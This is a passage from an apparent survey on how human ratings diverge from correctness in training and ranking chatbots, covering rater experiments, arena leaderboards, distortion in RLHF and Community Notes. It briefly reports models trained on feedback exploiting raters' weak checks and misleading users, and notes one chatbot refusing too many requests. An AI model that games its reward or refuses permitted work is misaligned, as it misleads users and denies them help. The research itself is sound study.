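More recent experiments test whether better conditions make raters more accurate, although they don't compare a model before and after training. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people with web access check 1,918 sentences from real replies by Google's Gemini models. High-quality human raters had supplied the reference labels. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI system that searched the web for evidence.

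Combining raters helped less than one might expect. A majority vote of five or six raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time, whereas a majority vote of five independent raters, each 75% accurate, would be right about 90% of the time. Many of the errors must have come from several raters misjudging the same difficult sentences.

In a later round, after the pool of raters had gained experience, unaided accuracy rose to 82.7%. Jain and colleagues attribute this to practice, but the raters also took longer, averaging about 2.4 minutes per sentence in the first round and 4.6 across the experiments in the later one. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the extra time, which would mean that a tight time limit makes raters look worse than they could be.

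The researchers also gave raters different parts of the AI system's output on 280 sentences where it had low confidence. Raters who saw only its search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% without help. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not fall when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to around 85% when the verdict was right but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. For the more experienced raters, the quotations made no difference, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence score lowered their accuracy.

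Assistance worked better in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), where people checked the requirements for court rulings against parties who had not responded to a claim. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct advice than they lost by following its errors. Results were less encouraging in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), on 122 items where the AI had low confidence. One form of help raised human accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right but produced no significant gain when it was wrong. When participants saw the AI's outputs directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

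AI assistance can therefore reduce the gap between approval and correctness, but an average gain in rater accuracy is not enough to show that it has. If the assistant and the policy make the same mistakes, raters may approve the errors they are supposed to catch. A developer should report rater accuracy separately for items the assistant gets right and items it gets wrong, and repeat the test as raters gain experience.

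### From the experiment to deployed products

The figures from Wen and colleagues probably exaggerate what happens in deployed products. Raters had three minutes, but reading one of the passages in full takes about 15. The models were small by current standards, and the reading model usually lacked the information it needed. In programming, the reward depended on only two simple tests, so a program could earn full reward while failing the other 32. A developer who has the full set of tests can reward correctness directly, as in the control run. Users can also discover failures that hired raters would miss, such as a program that crashes on their own data.

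But ordinary users may check less than these raters did. Wen and colleagues paid people for accuracy, trained them and removed more than a quarter of those they hired. Someone who clicks a thumbs-up has no such incentive and may never look for errors. The raters also judged a sample in which wrong outputs were common, which probably kept them alert. *Confirmation bias* (2025) stresses how hard it is to help people judge an AI they know is usually right. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the ones that remain may be harder to find. Despite their criticism, Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback from users rather than paid annotators has led real products to mislead people.

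The two simple tests are also defensible because they predicted raters' verdicts better than full correctness did (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49). Although they were a poor measure of whether a program worked, they were a fairly realistic model of how people check programs. The more serious problem is that the model trained on the same kind of test that its raters later used. A reward model with less predictable errors might be harder to exploit, or might have weaknesses that raters don't share.

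An effect in the same direction is plausible in deployed products, but its size can't be assumed to be the same. A developer can measure it by repeating the experiment with the product's own model and typical questions. Some raters should work at the speed of ordinary users, without a bonus for accuracy, and others should have as long as they want. If the false positive rate rises only for the hurried group, more careful checking would fix the problem. If it rises for both, the developer needs better evidence of correctness, such as unit tests or specialists' judgments. Including a version of the model trained on correctness also helps, as does confirming beforehand that both the policy and the reward model receive enough information to identify the right answer.

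Approval totals are a poor substitute for this experiment when most answers are correct. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time and raters' false positive rate rises from 41% to 65%, overall approval goes up by only 1.2 points, which a developer could mistake for a small improvement in quality.

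## Separating presentation from quality in public votes

The rater experiments in the previous section need questions with known answers. Public leaderboards collect votes on whatever people choose to ask, so the questions are realistic but have no answer key. Researchers therefore use the votes to estimate how much of a model's popularity comes from presentation, such as length, bold text and citations.

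### From anonymous votes to a ranking

An *arena* is a website where people compare language models without knowing which is which. On Chatbot Arena (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a user types any question and two models answer side by side. The user votes for one, declares a tie, marks both as bad, or keeps chatting until one seems better. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024, it had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models.

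The site favours pairs of models for which another vote would most reduce uncertainty, typically those of similar strength. It corrects for this with inverse-probability weighting, so that frequently chosen pairs don't dominate the result.

The site ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with one score per language model instead of one per answer. Arenas usually report these scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning and a 100-point lead means a 64% win rate. A model's rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share a rank.

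A high score means that voters often preferred a model's answers, for whatever reason. In 2024, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini ranked much higher than many people expected. The Interconnects newsletter article *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the model's battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and pointed to two causes: GPT-4o-mini used many lists and line breaks, and Claude refused too many requests. The formatting is a matter of presentation, but a user who gets a refusal instead of help has a good reason to vote for the other model.

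### Adding presentation to the model

LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, responded by adding presentation to the formula. With these extra terms, the probability that an answer from model A beats one from model B is

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\,\Delta_f\Big).$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' scores. $\Delta_f$ is the amount of feature $f$ in A's answer minus the amount in B's, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across all battles. The coefficient $\gamma_f$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning. The site estimates the scores and coefficients together, then ranks models by $\beta$ alone.

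*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) cites a length coefficient of 0.25 for Chatbot Arena. If two models have equal scores and their answers match on every other measured feature, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has a win rate of $\sigma(0.25)$, or 56.2%, and one that is two standard deviations longer has a win rate of 62.2%. One standard deviation of length is equivalent to 43 Elo points, so a model trailing by 43 points could draw level by writing answers that much longer, provided that voters respond to length itself.

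Coefficients expressed per standard deviation are hard to compare across sites. Suppose every extra 100 words adds 0.1 inside the brackets on two sites. If the standard deviation is 250 words on one and 140 on the other, the coefficients are 0.25 and 0.14, although voters on both sites respond to length in the same way. Researchers also measure the length difference in different ways. Some use the raw number of extra words, while others use the difference relative to the answers' length, so 100 extra words count for less between two long answers.

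LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed once the statistical model behind it included length and formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji count and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. The operator, now called Arena, warns that a positive tone may also correlate with better answers.

### Two arenas with different results on citations

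In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to models that search the web and cite what they find. They collected about 12,000 public votes on 13 models over seven weeks. To check that people weren't voting at random, they had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Leaving out ties, experts and users agreed 68% of the time, with a margin of error of at least 9 percentage points. If experts and users made independent errors at the same rate, this would mean each group was wrong 20% of the time. But Miroyan and colleagues point out that only the person who asked a question knows what they wanted, so the experts may be wrong in some of the disagreements.

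The 102 researchers who voted in SciArena's initial phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training. They asked questions about scientific literature and compared answers that cited papers. Zhao and colleagues removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points before anyone voted, and collected 20,832 votes. When a second researcher with a similar background judged 400 of the comparisons, the second judgment matched the original vote on 82% of them.

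The table gives the coefficients from both arenas, with the corresponding win rate for equal models in brackets.

| Feature | Search Arena | SciArena |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 (58.3%) | 0.141 (53.5%) |
| Number of citations | 0.209 (55.2%) | 0.039 (51.0%) |
| Citations that support the claim | 0.285 (57.1%) | 0.155 (53.9%) |
| Irrelevant citations | 0.273 (56.8%) | −0.154 (46.2%), including contradicting ones |

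In Search Arena, irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, and Miroyan and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of citations may sway users. In SciArena, irrelevant citations were associated with losing. Expertise may explain the difference, since the researchers who vote in SciArena know the literature and are probably more likely to notice a citation that doesn't fit, but the arenas also differ in other ways.

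Each model in Search Arena ran its own search, so a longer list of citations could be a sign of a more thorough search. One model won 63.9% of its battles with a large search window and 57.6% with a medium one, and models with larger windows also cited more sources. In SciArena, both models received the same 30 passages, so the number of citations was a much weaker sign of how well a model had searched.

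Longer answers also tend to contain more claims and so more citations, both relevant and irrelevant. Irrelevant citations could therefore correlate with winning even if voters ignored them and preferred the more complete answer.

Search Arena used a language model to label the citations in about 800 conversations, and labelling errors could also have affected the result. If the model often labelled supporting citations as irrelevant, the two coefficients would be closer together than they should be. The result is therefore consistent with voters failing to check citations, but does not establish that they failed to.

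*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena comparisons and found that an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. SciArena's own coefficient implies that such an answer would be about one point more likely to win.

Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their *diversity*, which they measured with the formula

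$$-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source $i$. Ten citations to ten different papers score 3.3, while ten citations to the same paper score 0. More diverse citations raised the chance of winning by 1.8 points per standard deviation. The analysis also controlled for length and for how much of an answer's content was missing from its rival.

An answer with more citations usually cites more papers and may also cover more material, so without these controls the coefficient on citation count partly reflects those differences. With the controls, it measures how votes vary with citation count when the number of papers and the amount of material are held constant. Readers may find the extra citations cluttered. This difference in what the coefficient measures probably explains much of the reversal, although Hou and colleagues also used a subset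 of the votes and a different statistical model.

The effects had the same signs in 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, another set of scientific questions with expert judges, where diversity added 11.7 points and the number of citations subtracted 6.5. Answers whose citations didn't match their reference lists also did worse. But one standard deviation of extra length added 21.4 points in ResearchQA and had no clear effect in the SciArena reanalysis, so not all expert judges have a weak preference for length.

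Search Arena also allows a rough comparison between votes and factual accuracy. Miroyan and colleagues tested ten of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 90.6% correctly and GPT-4o mini 91.2%, but their win rates in the arena were 66.7% and 29.3%. Their accuracy on simple facts was too similar to explain the gap in win rates. The gap could still reflect quality rather than presentation, because only about a fifth of the arena's questions were factual lookups and the models may have differed greatly on the rest.

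### Adjusting the French leaderboard

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) tested whether adjusting for presentation makes an arena ranking a better measure of capability. They used 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, and measured only the text that was visible when each person voted. Their full statistical model covered 116 language models and adjusted for formatting, length, readability, sentence structure and variety of vocabulary.

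In the full model, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning. The same increase in vocabulary variety was associated with 16.8% higher odds, and in length with 8.3%. For two evenly matched models, 11% higher odds mean a win rate of 52.6%.

Such figures depend heavily on what else is in the model. Bold text was associated with 27% higher odds when it was the only presentation feature, 19% after the researchers added other kinds of formatting, and 11% after they added length and language. Because long answers often contain more headings, lists and bold text, the regression divides a shared association among length and these formatting features. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore warn against reading any of the figures as a feature's own contribution.

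The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which uses a lot of formatting, fell 48 places, while the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. In July 2026, the live leaderboard used different data and a narrower adjustment, which moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first.

To find out which ranking was better, Zilinskas and colleagues compared both with benchmarks that don't use votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, which covered 38 of the models. Its rank correlation with the arena was 0.717 before any adjustment, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks, and the full adjustment lowered it on six. The results therefore give no evidence that adjustment brought the ranking closer to capability. They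 also don't establish that it made the ranking worse, because every confidence interval included no change.

One possible reason is that stronger models also present their answers more elaborately. A model's average use of formatting correlated at 0.60 with its unadjusted rating, so adjusting for formatting could remove some of the difference in ability. The benchmarks are an imperfect reference too, because several test difficult maths, science or programming, which may have little to do with answering an everyday question in French well. The Epoch comparison doesn't include GPT-5.3, so it can't show whether that model's large rise was justified.

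### Why a coefficient does not show bias

The results so far are consistent with two different accounts of how people vote. Suppose two equally strong models meet in 1,000 battles and the longer answer wins 562. In the first account, the extra length doesn't improve the answers, but it impresses voters. In the second, voters ignore length and pick the better answer. The longer answer is better in 400 battles because it includes something useful, and the shorter one is better in 276. Voters choose at random in the other 324, which gives the longer answer another 162 wins. Both accounts produce 562 wins and a length coefficient of 0.25.

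More generally, suppose voters respond to length with strength $\gamma$ and to quality with strength $\kappa$, and that quality rises by $\rho$ for each standard deviation of length. A regression that includes length but not quality gives a coefficient of roughly

$$\hat\gamma \approx \gamma + \kappa\rho.$$

Only the first term is a response to length itself. More votes give a more precise estimate of the sum, but they can't separate the two terms. The models' own scores can't separate them either, because those scores account for one model being better than another on average, but not for the same model writing a longer answer when it has more information to give.

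Adjusting for length removes an error from the ranking if voters are impressed by length alone, but it penalises models for being thorough if longer answers are better.

Some evidence from Compar:IA fits the second account. Among answers of below-median length, a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. Short answers may often leave out something users need, while longer ones have less to gain from added length. But the same pattern could appear if voters are merely impressed by length up to a certain point.

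Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, and 3.1% higher odds when they voted after several. That could mean people rely less on appearance once they know more about the models. But users choose whether to continue, so those who voted later may have had different questions or reasons for voting.

### Randomising the presentation

An arena can separate the effects of presentation and quality by randomly changing the presentation while keeping the content fixed. For example, it could remove the bold formatting from one of the two answers in each battle, chosen by a coin toss. Because the choice is random, differences in quality cancel out on average. If the answers that keep their bold text win significantly more than half the battles, the formatting changed the votes.

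Such a test is practical. If bold text raised the win rate from 50% to 52.6%, an arena would need about 2,900 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Chatbot Arena was already receiving 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day in early 2024.

In a limited experiment of this kind, Search Arena randomly displayed citations in either the provider's own style or a standard one and found no significant effect on votes or rankings. The experiment didn't vary the number of citations or their relevance, so it doesn't show whether irrelevant citations persuade people. An arena could test that without showing users false references by finding real answers with irrelevant citations and deleting those citations from a random half of the answers.

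Length is harder to randomise because a shorter answer usually contains less information. Researchers could condense some answers and have experts confirm that nothing useful is missing, or lengthen others with repetition. If voters preferred the repetitive version, extra information could not explain the preference.

Hou and colleagues changed citations while keeping the text of the answers fixed, but tested only LLM judges. Wrong publication years or scrambled titles in the reference list made the judges 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points less likely to prefer an answer. Incorrect past years lowered preference more than future years did, even though a future publication year is obviously wrong. The judges had no access to the sources, so people who can open a cited paper may react differently.

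Even when presentation is randomised, its effect on votes is a gap only relative to some reference objective. Bold text that wins votes without changing the content creates a gap if the objective is correctness, but it may be a real improvement if the objective is what users would endorse on reflection. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a review of 103 studies in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn on average.

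Including answers with known errors would make the experiment more informative. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge deliberately flawed answers, and they report a concerning bias in how these judges rated answers with factual errors. An arena could randomise formatting on both correct and flawed answers. If bold text raises approval only for correct answers, it probably helps readers recognise them, but if it also raises approval for flawed ones, it increases the false positive rate.

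### Private testing and selective submission

A developer can also widen the gap by choosing which model to submit. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a few developers privately test several versions of a model before release and withdraw scores they didn't like. One developer tested 27 versions this way. According to Cohere, an AI company involved in the study, the analysis covered 2 million battles and 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025.

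Choosing the highest of many scores exaggerates a model's popularity even if every version is equally good. If a developer tests 27 identical versions and each score has a standard error of 5 Elo points, the highest score will be about 10 points too high on average. Collecting new votes after release would remove this error.

If a developer chooses a version that appeals more to voters, collecting new votes would not remove the effect of that choice. Suppose the versions' true popularity has a standard deviation of 20 points, and that quality and presentation contribute to it equally and independently. The most popular of 27 versions will be about 40 points above average, with about 20 points coming from quality and 20 from presentation. Voters will still prefer it by about 40 points after release, so the 20 points from presentation are a gap between votes and quality that the developer created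 by selecting for votes.

The operator first replied on social media that its policy already stopped developers from reporting only their highest test score. "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly", it wrote. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this missed the paper's point. If the published score comes from new votes, the policy deals with lucky measurements, but a developer can still release whichever version voters liked most.

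LMArena's longer reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, promised improvements but disputed some of the researchers' figures. It put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 40.9%, not 8.8%, because the lower figure left out models with public weights, such as Llama and Gemma. It also disputed the claim that testing before release could raise a score by more than 100 points. To gain 100 points by choosing the best of 27 versions, a developer would need versions whose scores had a standard deviation of about 50 points. Small variations on one model might not differ that much, but versions that write in very different styles could.

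The study also criticised the arena for including some companies' models in far more battles than others. Willison's summary lists Google and OpenAI among those companies. More battles can give a developer more examples of what arena voters like, which it can use in training. Cohere warns that this leads developers to improve their arena scores instead of making real progress.

The operator has since written down more of its rules. In September, LMArena (2025) promised a public log of changes to its method and published a policy limiting the leaderboard to generally available models. The current version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, narrows the listing to "first-party foundation models" available worldwide. The operator also publishes its ranking code and part of its data, so outsiders can check the calculations. But the listing rules don't show how many versions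 of a model a developer tried first.

Search Arena and SciArena avoided private testing by excluding unreleased models. An arena that allows private testing could publish the number of versions a developer tested, along with the released model's score from new votes. To measure how much choosing among those versions widened the gap between approval and ground truth, the developer would also have to test every version against the reference objective.

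## Measuring what is lost when many people's feedback is combined

Combining votes can favour the worse option even if nobody games the system and every rater judges correctly. The reference objective for measuring this is an answer's average *utility*, where utility is how much the answer is worth to a user on a scale from 0 to 1. Users can then want different things without anyone being wrong.

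Suppose a chatbot can give answer A or answer B to a question.

| Share of users | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.66 |

The majority slightly prefers A and the minority strongly prefers B, so B is worth more on average. But a comparison records only which answer someone picked. If each user follows a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities, the probability that user $i$ picks A is

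$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u_i(A)-u_i(B))\big),$$

where $\beta$ is how sharply choices follow utilities. (It is a different number from the $\beta$ that sets how strongly training favours high-reward outputs.)

At a sharpness of 10, members of the majority pick A 73% of the time and members of the minority almost never do, so A wins 43.9% of comparisons and B correctly comes out ahead. At 50, the majority picks A 99.3% of the time, and A wins 59.6%. Both groups now choose almost without variation, so their choices no longer show that the minority cares eight times as much as the majority. A policy trained to give the winning answer would deliver an average utility of 0.40 instead of 0.66, which is lower by a factor of 1.65.

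The winner changes at a sharpness of about 16. Raters who waver over small differences are therefore more useful here than raters who never do. A developer can roughly estimate the sharpness by asking people the same question twice. If they don't remember their first answer, members of the majority would contradict themselves 39% of the time at a sharpness of 10 and 1.3% of the time at 50.

### Distortion

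Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of loss for a whole training method. A method's *distortion* is

$$\max_{\text{populations}}\; \frac{\text{best achievable average utility}}{\text{average utility the method delivers}},$$

with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that the method never loses anything, and a distortion of 5 means that some population would get only a fifth of what it could have had. The factor of 1.65 is the loss for one particular population, so it is a lower limit on the distortion of any method that picks A there.

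Gölz and colleagues compared RLHF with *Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF), which treats the choice of policy as a game between two players instead of giving each answer a score. Each player proposes a policy, and the player whose answers people prefer wins. NLHF looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats on average. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the result is a mixture of the three.

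The table gives the approximate distortion when $\beta$ is large.

| Method | Policy can move any distance from the starting model | Policy has to stay close |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | between $\beta$ and $\beta^2/4$ | can grow exponentially with $\beta$ |
| NLHF | $\beta/2$ | $\beta/2$ |
| Lowest possible with one comparison per user | $\beta/2$ | $\beta/2$ |

At a sharpness of 10, NLHF never loses more than a factor of 5, and RLHF without a limit on distance never loses more than a factor of 25, though actual losses may be far smaller. In the example above, which has only two answers, both methods pick whichever answer wins more comparisons, so at a sharpness of 50 both pick A and lose the same factor of 1.65.

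The results for RLHF without a distance limit also apply to leaderboards that rank models by a Bradley-Terry fit.

### Why some loss is unavoidable

Comparisons exaggerate small preferences relative to large ones. At a sharpness of $\beta = 10$, a utility difference of 0.01 moves the chance of winning from 50% to 52.5%. A difference of 1 is a hundred times as large, but it moves the chance from 50% to almost 100%, only about twenty times as far. Each unit of utility therefore counts about five times as much in the small difference as in the large one, which explains the factor of $\beta/2$.

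Gölz and colleagues construct a population that exploits this fully. At a sharpness of 10, for example, 4.8% of users value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. The special answer's average utility is 0.048, about five times that of any other. Yet every pair of answers splits the comparisons exactly 50–50, because the few users who strongly prefer the special answer balance the many who slightly prefer the others. More data would therefore not help identify the best answer. A method can only guess, and with a large number of answers to choose from, it will nearly always guess wrong.

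Halpern and colleagues state that, even with only two answers, win rates can't establish which has the higher average utility unless the chance of winning increases linearly with the difference in utility.

Asking each person more than once can help. In the population just described, someone who has picked the special answer once will pick it again over a different rival 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for any other answer. The enthusiasts account for the difference. A standard Bradley-Terry fit ignores this difference because it treats two votes by one person like votes by two people. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover which types of voter exist. Response times might also help, since people may take longer over choices they care less about.

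### The dispute over RLHF's worst case

The exponential result for RLHF needs a more unusual situation. Following Gölz and colleagues' construction at a sharpness of 10, suppose there are three answers, C, D and E. Of every 1,000 users, 999 value C at 0.1, D at 0 and E at 1. The remaining user values D at 1 and both C and E at 0. C's average utility is about 0.1 and D's is 0.001.

The starting model gives C and D half the time each and almost never gives E. The limit on KL divergence lets training shift all the probability to C or to D, but not to E. C is the obvious choice, and it also wins 73% of its comparisons with D.

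Now suppose that almost all the comparisons involve E. Both C and D nearly always lose to it, but D wins 0.105% of the time, because of its one supporter, and C only 0.062%. If E is at least 1,100 times as likely as C or D to be drawn for a comparison, the reward model learns mainly from these comparisons and scores D above C. RLHF then moves the policy to D, and users get a hundredth of what they could have had. NLHF avoids this because it directly compares C and D, which are the answers the policy can give.

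In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues replied in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the distribution of answers that people compare and the distribution of answers that the starting model gives. Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both this paper and the original. The new paper assumes that the developer cuts rewards off at fixed limits (*clipping*). In a representative case, distortion then grows roughly as $\beta B$, where $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer is in one distribution than in the other. With no mismatch, distortion is proportional to $\beta$, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

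The two results are compatible. Gölz and colleagues allowed the comparisons to come from any distribution and explicitly left the matching case open. Oko and colleagues included the mismatch as a quantity in their formula and added clipping. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives the same explanation for the exponential loss and also suggests that losses would be smaller without a strong mismatch.

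The loss in a particular system therefore depends on how well its comparison data match its starting model. The summary that accompanies *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls the loss "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme", and the 1,100-fold imbalance above is extreme. But developers who train on public preference data have some mismatch, because other models wrote the answers. Malik and colleagues didn't measure distortion, but they found that policies got much worse when the reward model came from a different starting model or different prompts, which suggests that similar problems occur in practice.

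### Borda count and hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain the loss differently. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what instructions they had, or how tired they were. The standard fit merges all of this into one score per answer, which produces a Borda ranking, and they attribute the loss to that ranking.

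The reason for that ranking is visible in the fit itself. At the optimum, the average win rate that the model predicts for each answer has to equal the observed one:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big],$$

where $z$ is a randomly drawn rival. The right-hand side rises with $r(y)$, so a higher Borda score always goes with a higher reward.

If each rater always picks the answer they value more, an answer's Borda score can also be written as the average of its percentile ranks in the raters' own orderings. The score then doesn't reflect how strong preferences are, because a rater's favourite gets the top rank whether they slightly prefer it or desperately need it.

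Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a college admissions chatbot. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If including the information lowers utility by 0.05 for 80% of users and raises it by 0.9 for the other 20%, average utility rises by 0.14. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving the information out, so training removes it.

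Under mild conditions, the reward model's Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context only adds independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this noise condition because the differences between users are concentrated in one answer. Ignoring strong preferences can also be an advantage, since catering to whoever holds the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

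Another weakness of Borda scores, unrelated to intensity, is that they depend on which other answers are in the pool. Suppose answer A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. A's average win rate is 57.5% and B's is 55%, so A ranks first. If the pool also contains a paraphrase of C that fares exactly as C does, A's average falls to 56.7% and B's rises to 60%, so B ranks first even though nobody's preferences have changed. Language models produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a fix that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but it requires the developer to decide when two answers count as close.

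These results assume that the reward model can give any answer any score. A real reward model scores all answers with the same parameters, and Halpern and colleagues report a proof that this constraint can make it reverse even a preference that every rater shares.

### Detecting hidden disagreement

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version the model predicts a mean $m$ and a spread $s$ for each answer, and the chance that answer $a$ beats answer $b$ is

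$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_a-m_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 1, the first answer wins 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5, but 64% of the time when both are 2. The model learns wide spreads for answers on which raters' choices conflict. It doesn't need to know who the raters were.

To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

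$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average squared spread}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the text of the answers explains all the variation in utility, and lower values mean that hidden context matters more.

They tested this on a public dataset in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. With the halves separate, $r^2$ was 0.89 and 0.77. With the halves combined and no labels to show which criterion applied, it fell to 0.53, so the method detected the conflict without those labels. A second version of the model showed the same pattern at lower values (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so a developer should compare $r^2$ only between datasets tested with the same version.

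The conflict also affected how reward models scored responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that an ordinary model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of these prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on harmlessness. In the second version, scoring each answer near the bottom of its predicted range reduced the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

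A low $r^2$ is a warning, but it doesn't identify the cause, since careless raters and principled disagreement would both lower it. It also doesn't measure how much utility is lost, which depends on how much each side cares.

### What data with several raters per item show

Zhang and colleagues found that raters disagreed on 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in another. In 11% of all pairs in the first collection and 15% in the second, each reply had at least one rater who considered it significantly better. Agreement between raters, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily, was only 0.27 and 0.39 respectively. Zhang and colleagues obtained the full second collection. Its usual public release leaves out items with high disagreement, so measurements made on that release would underestimate disagreement.

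They also trained reward models that predict a distribution of scores. These models distinguished pairs that divided the raters from pairs on which they agreed better than standard models did, with an AUROC 0.16 higher. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

Another estimate comes from PRISM, a dataset of conversations and ratings from 1,500 people around the world. *PEBS* (2026) describes a reward model with 7 billion parameters that was trained on the pooled choices of 1,113 participants and predicted 64% of the choices of 278 others. A model with 0.5 billion parameters scored about three percentage points lower, so model size is probably not the main cause of the errors. But the other 36% still mix real differences of taste with inconsistency by individual raters.

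Separating them requires data that record which choices came from the same person. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), most early preference datasets don't record this, but PRISM and the newer Community Alignment dataset were built with differences between people in mind. Community Alignment has 233,000 comparisons from representative samples in five countries. *PRISM-X* also cites an analysis in which Reddit users preferred informal replies and PRISM participants preferred formal ones. A reward model trained on both would learn a style in between, which could suit neither group.

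These figures all measure disagreement, not distortion. In the example with answers A and B, the split would still be 60–40 if the minority preferred B by only 0.05. A would then be the better choice on average, so picking it would lose nothing.

A developer can estimate the loss in a real system by having a random sample of users rate each candidate answer on a numerical scale, then subtracting the average rating of the reward model's top-ranked answer from the highest average rating. If 100 users reported the utilities in the example exactly, the difference of 0.26 between A and B would have a margin of error of about 0.09. Small samples are therefore enough to detect losses of this size on one question, but estimating the loss across the whole system would require many questions.

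It is harder to tell whether one person's 0.9 means the same as another's. If the 40% who favour B just use more of the scale, their preferences only look stronger. Some researchers stretch each rater's scores to fill the whole scale. With only these two answers, each rater's preferred answer would then score 1 and the other 0, making A the better choice by 0.60 to 0.40. No amount of data can show which version is right, so a study has to state how it made the scales comparable and whether the result holds under the alternative.

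An average can also hide losses to particular groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) points out that NLHF's guarantee covers the population as a whole, not groups within it. Chatbots with information about their users can give different answers to different people. If the chatbot in the example could distinguish the two groups, giving A to one and B to the other would raise average utility to 0.72, above the 0.66 of the best single answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines the loss for each participant and group.

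### Community Notes: requiring agreement between opposed raters

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on the social network X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. The system is designed to show a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, rather than to count votes. Meta, TikTok and Google have introduced similar systems.

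The method dates from the system's pilot, which *Birdwatch* (2022) describes. It counts the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0 and predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is a general baseline and $i_u$ is how lenient the user is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, which X infers entirely from who agrees with whom. If both have the same sign, the predicted rating goes up. The remaining term, $i_n$, is the note's helpfulness after accounting for viewpoint and leniency. X shows the note if $i_n$ is at least 0.40.

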